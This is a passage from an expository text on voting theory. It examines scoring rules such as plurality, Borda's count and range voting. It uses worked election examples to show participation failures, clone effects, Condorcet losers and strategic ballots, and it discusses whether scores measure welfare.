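For a composite rule, the condition applies to all the lists together. For example, plurality voting with ties broken by the *fewest* second places has the lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). This rule is symmetric and consistent, but a third place is worth more than a second place. With one acb ballot and one bca ballot, a and b tie. If a cab voter joins, all three candidates have one first place, and b wins alone because it has no second places. The new voter prefers a to b, so they would have gotten a better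 result by not voting.

### Points that reward last places

Young's axioms do not require points to favour the top of the ballot, so they allow the list (0, 0, 1), which elects the alternative with the most last places. If every voter submits abc, c wins. The rule also violates participation. With one abc ballot and one bca ballot, a and c tie, but if a bac voter joins, c, that voter's last choice, wins alone.

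Faithfulness excludes this rule but not the list (10, 0, 9, 0), which gives third place more points than second. Monotonicity excludes both. With one voter for each ranking, all alternatives tie. Moving a up one place on one ballot, from position i+1 to position i, then changes its total by sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁. If this difference were negative, a would stop winning because it moved up, which monotonicity forbids.

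If points never increase down the ranking, b also cannot finish ahead of a when every voter prefers a to b, though the two may tie. Under antiplurality, for example, a single abc ballot elects both a and b.

### Alternatives that enter or leave

Young's theorem fixes the set of alternatives, so the points for three alternatives need not be related to the points for four. A rule could use plurality voting for three and Borda's count for four and satisfy the axioms at both sizes. If three voters submit abcd and two submit bcad, this rule elects b with 12 points to a's 11. If d withdraws, a wins by three votes to two, although every voter had ranked d last.

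Using the same method for every number of candidates does not solve the problem. Suppose four voters submit acb, three submit bca and two submit cba. Plurality voting elects a and ranks b second. If a withdraws, c beats b by six votes to three. A scoring rule's ranking therefore does not reliably predict who would win if the winner dropped out.

Clones, which every voter ranks next to one another, cause trouble for scoring rules in general. For rules that choose sets of winners, composition-consistency requires that cloning one alternative not change whether any other alternative wins. It also requires a clone to win exactly when it wins among the clones alone and would win the election if the other clones withdrew. No faithful scoring rule satisfies even the first part. With three alternatives, set the points at 1, t and 0 and compare two small elections, each of which begins with only a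 and b:

| Before cloning | After cloning | Totals | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab, ba: a and b tie | aa′b, baa′ | a 1 + t, a′ t, b 1 | b still wins, so t ≤ 0 |
| ab, ba, ba: b wins | abb′, bb′a, b′ba | a 1, b 1 + 2t, b′ 1 + t | a still loses, so t > 0 |

If a second place is worth something, candidate a gains from a clone that no voter prefers to it. If a second place is worth nothing, the two clones of b split b's support and a catches up. The argument relies only on adding and comparing scores, so it also applies to composite rules. Without faithfulness, the only scoring rule that fully satisfies composition-consistency is the one under which every candidate always wins.

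Under Borda's count, the first effect can change the winner. If three voters rank a above b and two rank b above a, a wins. Add a clone of b that every voter ranks just below b, and b wins by 7 points to 6. Under plurality voting, a clone can instead hurt the candidate it resembles. Suppose five voters prefer a to b and four prefer b. If a's supporters split three to two between a and its clone, b wins with four votes.

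Plurality voting keeps part of the guarantee. Its winner still wins if a rival is cloned, or if the winner is cloned and every voter ranks the original above the copies. It is the only faithful scoring rule with both properties. In the first election in the table, a positive t makes candidate b lose when its rival is cloned, and a negative t makes candidate a lose when a itself is cloned.

### Head-to-head winners and losers

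No scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner, as the nine-voter election showed. A weaker requirement is that a rule never elect a *Condorcet loser*, an alternative that loses every head-to-head contest. Among simple scoring rules, only Borda's count meets this requirement when there are three or more alternatives.

An alternative's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets across its head-to-head contests. A Condorcet loser gets less than half the votes in each contest, so its score is below average and it cannot win. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner's score is above average, so it cannot come last.

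The proof that the other rules fail uses the fact that, among simple scoring rules, only Borda's count, its reverse and the rule under which everyone wins have the cancellation property. With a single voter, the last two elect that voter's last choice, which is a Condorcet loser. Any other simple scoring rule violates cancellation, so in some profile every pairwise contest is tied but only some alternatives win.

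Let w be one of those winners. Add up the versions of the profile produced by all the relabellings that leave w in place. Every pairwise contest is still tied in the sum. Since w wins in every version and each rival fails to win in at least one, w wins alone in the sum by consistency. Take many copies of this sum and add a single ballot that ranks w last. By continuity w still wins alone, although it loses every pairwise contest by one vote.

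Much smaller examples exist for familiar rules. If three voters rank the candidates cab, two rank them abc and two rank them bac, plurality voting elects c, who loses head-to-head to both a and b by four votes to three. If two voters rank them acb, two bca and one abc, antiplurality elects c, who loses head-to-head to both a and b by three votes to two.

### Winning without carrying a district

A candidate can win an election under a consistent voting rule without carrying any district. Suppose that under plurality voting, a beats b by five votes to four in one district, and c beats b by five to four in another. When the districts merge, b wins with eight votes to five each for a and c. This does not violate consistency, which applies only when the districts have a winner in common.

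In fact, every symmetric and consistent rule for three or more alternatives allows a candidate to win this way, unless it always elects everyone. Myerson's proof supplies profiles q(a), q(b) and q(c) that each elect one alternative alone. Any two of them together tie their two winners, and all three together tie a, b and c. Let one district be 3q(a) + 2q(b), which elects a alone, and let the other be 3q(c) + 2q(b), which elects c alone. Their union is

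3(q(a) + q(b) + q(c)) + q(b).

The part in brackets ties a, b and c, so the final q(b) makes b the only winner.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the overall result stays the same when a district's collective ranking replaces its members' ballots. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) studies a condition called representative consistency and shows that Borda's count violates it. In the paper's example, there are three alternatives and three voters. One voter ranks a first and ties the rest, another is indifferent among all the alternatives, and the third ranks b first and ties the rest. a and b tie with 8 points each, against 7 for c. If the first two voters form a district, their collective ranking puts a above b and c, who tie. When both members cast that ranking, only the indifferent voter's ballot changes, and a beats b by 8 points to 7.

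### Honest ballots

Participation compares an honest ballot only with abstaining, so a rule can satisfy it and still reward a dishonest ballot. If three voters submit abc and two submit bac, Borda's count elects a by 8 points to 7. If the two voters who prefer b move a to last place, b wins by 7 points to 6.

Every simple scoring rule for three alternatives whose points never increase from first place to last offers some opportunity of this kind, except the rule that ties all the alternatives. The points can again be set at 1, t and 0, with t between 0 and 1.

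- If t is positive, voters whose second choice narrowly leads their favourite can rank the second choice last, which takes t points from it on each ballot.
- If t is less than 1, voters whose favourite has no chance can rank their second choice first, which adds 1 − t points to it on each ballot. This helps if their last choice narrowly leads their second.

Plurality voting allows only the latter, antiplurality allows only the former, and every rule between them allows both.

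### Whether scores measure welfare

The theorems derive the scores from the rule's choices, not from how voters feel. Scoring rules therefore maximize a total that need not be welfare, whereas utilitarianism holds that the best option is the one with the greatest total welfare. Plurality voting gives 0 points to both second and last place, but this does not mean that voters are indifferent between them. Likewise, b gets the same score from Myerson's two abc voters, who value it very differently.

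Scores can also represent evidence about which alternative is correct, without measuring anyone's welfare. *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato 2011) assumes that one alternative is objectively correct and that each ballot is a noisy signal of which one it is. A voting rule can then be interpreted as choosing the most probable alternative if and only if it is a scoring rule. For example, suppose there are three alternatives and that, if a is correct, a voter submits each ranking with probability 2/7 if it puts a first, 1/7 if it puts a second, and 1/14 if it puts a last. Each additional Borda point for a then doubles a ballot's probability. If voters are independent, the probability of the whole profile is proportional to 2 raised to a's Borda total, so the Borda winner is the alternative whose correctness would make the observed ballots most probable.

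The welfare reading is more plausible when voters assign the numbers themselves. Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, characterizes two such rules. Under *formally utilitarian voting*, voters give each alternative any number they like, and the alternative with the highest total wins. *Range voting* works the same way, except that the numbers must lie between 0 and 1.

Both characterizations begin with anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity in Myerson's form, which lead to scoring rules. Pivato adds two further conditions, which *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, a summary on a website about the method, defines as follows:

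- **Expressiveness:** one rule is at least as expressive as another if it allows every ballot that the other allows and gives the same results when voters use only those ballots.
- **No minority overrides:** a rule has minority overrides if a single voter can always change the outcome, however the others vote.

Formally utilitarian voting is the most expressive of these scoring rules, because a ballot under any of them amounts to a list of scores, and formally utilitarian voting lets a voter submit any list. But it also lets a small minority override a large majority. If a thousand voters give 1 point to candidate a and none to candidate b, one voter can elect b by giving 2,000 points to b and none to a.

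Range voting is the most expressive scoring rule without minority overrides. In any such rule, the gap between the highest and lowest scores on a ballot must have an upper limit, or a single voter could overcome any lead. Rescaling the scores so that this limit is 1, then shifting each ballot so that its lowest score is 0, doesn't change the winners. Every ballot then consists of numbers between 0 and 1, which range voting allows.

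The case for reading these rules as utilitarian is that Pivato derives summation from axioms that concern only which alternatives win. By contrast, Chebotarev and Shamis note that for procedures that output scores instead of winners, reinforcement simply means that scores add up across groups. Someone who already believes that ballots should express how much voters care can add that expressiveness is a virtue. Hillinger's *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (2005) uses "utilitarian voting" for any rule that lets voters score every alternative on a permitted scale, including approval voting.

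The main difficulty is that the axioms restrict how ballots are combined but not how voters turn their feelings into ballots. A theorem by Macé illustrates this for a fixed set of at least three voters who grade candidates from 0 to 1. Under four conditions, the rule must convert each grade into a value by some continuous increasing function and then add up the values. One of these conditions is that voters who grade two candidates equally do not affect the choice between them. The function could leave the grade unchanged or, for example, square it. If candidate a receives the grades 1, 0 and 0.5, and candidate b receives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, adding the grades elects b by 1.7 to 1.5, but adding their squares elects a by 1.25 to 0.97.

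Macé needs two more conditions to single out the plain sum. Pivato's axioms cannot distinguish adding scores from adding their squares, because they treat ballots as arbitrary signals. Adding squares is range voting with the ballots relabeled, so that a voter writes 0.6 to give 0.36 points. Conditions on which candidates win cannot establish whether 0.6 means six tenths of the welfare that 1 represents, because that depends on the voters.

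Macé observes that range voting uses the utilitarian formula but limits the scores, which stops one voter from dictating the result. The limit also prevents voters with more at stake from showing it. Suppose two people would each gain one unit of welfare if a wins instead of b, and a third would lose ten. If all three use the full range of a scale from 0 to 1, a wins by 2 points to 1, although b gives the greater total welfare.

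One response is to accept equal weight as part of the ideal. *Relative utilitarianism* rescales each person's utilities so that their best alternative gets 1 and their worst gets 0, then adds them up. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for it in 1999, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a new set of axioms. Because of the rescaling, the outcome depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose three people value a, b and c at 1, 0.8 and 0, and two value them at 0, 1 and 0. Then b wins by 4.4 to 3. If c becomes unavailable, the first three people's utilities for a and b become 1 and 0, and a wins by 3 to 2.

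Zhao (2021), in *An Axiomatization of Range Voting with Qualitative Judgement*, responds by giving the numbers a fixed meaning, arguing that there is otherwise no good reason to add them. A score of 1 means that the alternative is perfect for the voter, 0 means the opposite, and 0.5 means no opinion. Zhao's new axiom requires two groups of equal size with opposite attitudes to cancel out. For example, if one group's collective score for an alternative is 0.7 and the other's is 0.3, the union's score must be 0.5. The average is the only collective score that satisfies this axiom and four others.

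If scores have a fixed meaning, their levels matter as well as their differences. Zhao proposes that a winner must average more than 0.5, so that voters can reject every candidate. If a averages 0.4 and b averages 0.3, nobody wins. If every voter raises both scores by 0.2, a wins with 0.6. Ordinary range voting elects a both times, because adding the same amount to every alternative's score never changes the winner. The fixed meaning is therefore Zhao's addition to the rule, and the average measures satisfaction only if voters accept it. Voters also have a reason to misreport their satisfaction. A voter whose honest scores are 1 for a and 0.6 for b helps a most in a close race between them by giving b 0.

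A rule can also serve utilitarian ends without adding up scores. Pivato (2013) shows in *Statistical utilitarianism* that in large populations with certain statistical regularities, voting rules can often identify an alternative whose total utility is the highest or close to it. These rules include the Borda count, approval voting and relative utilitarianism, but also every Condorcet method. The results depend on assumptions about how utilities are distributed in the population, and the consistency axiom includes no such assumptions.
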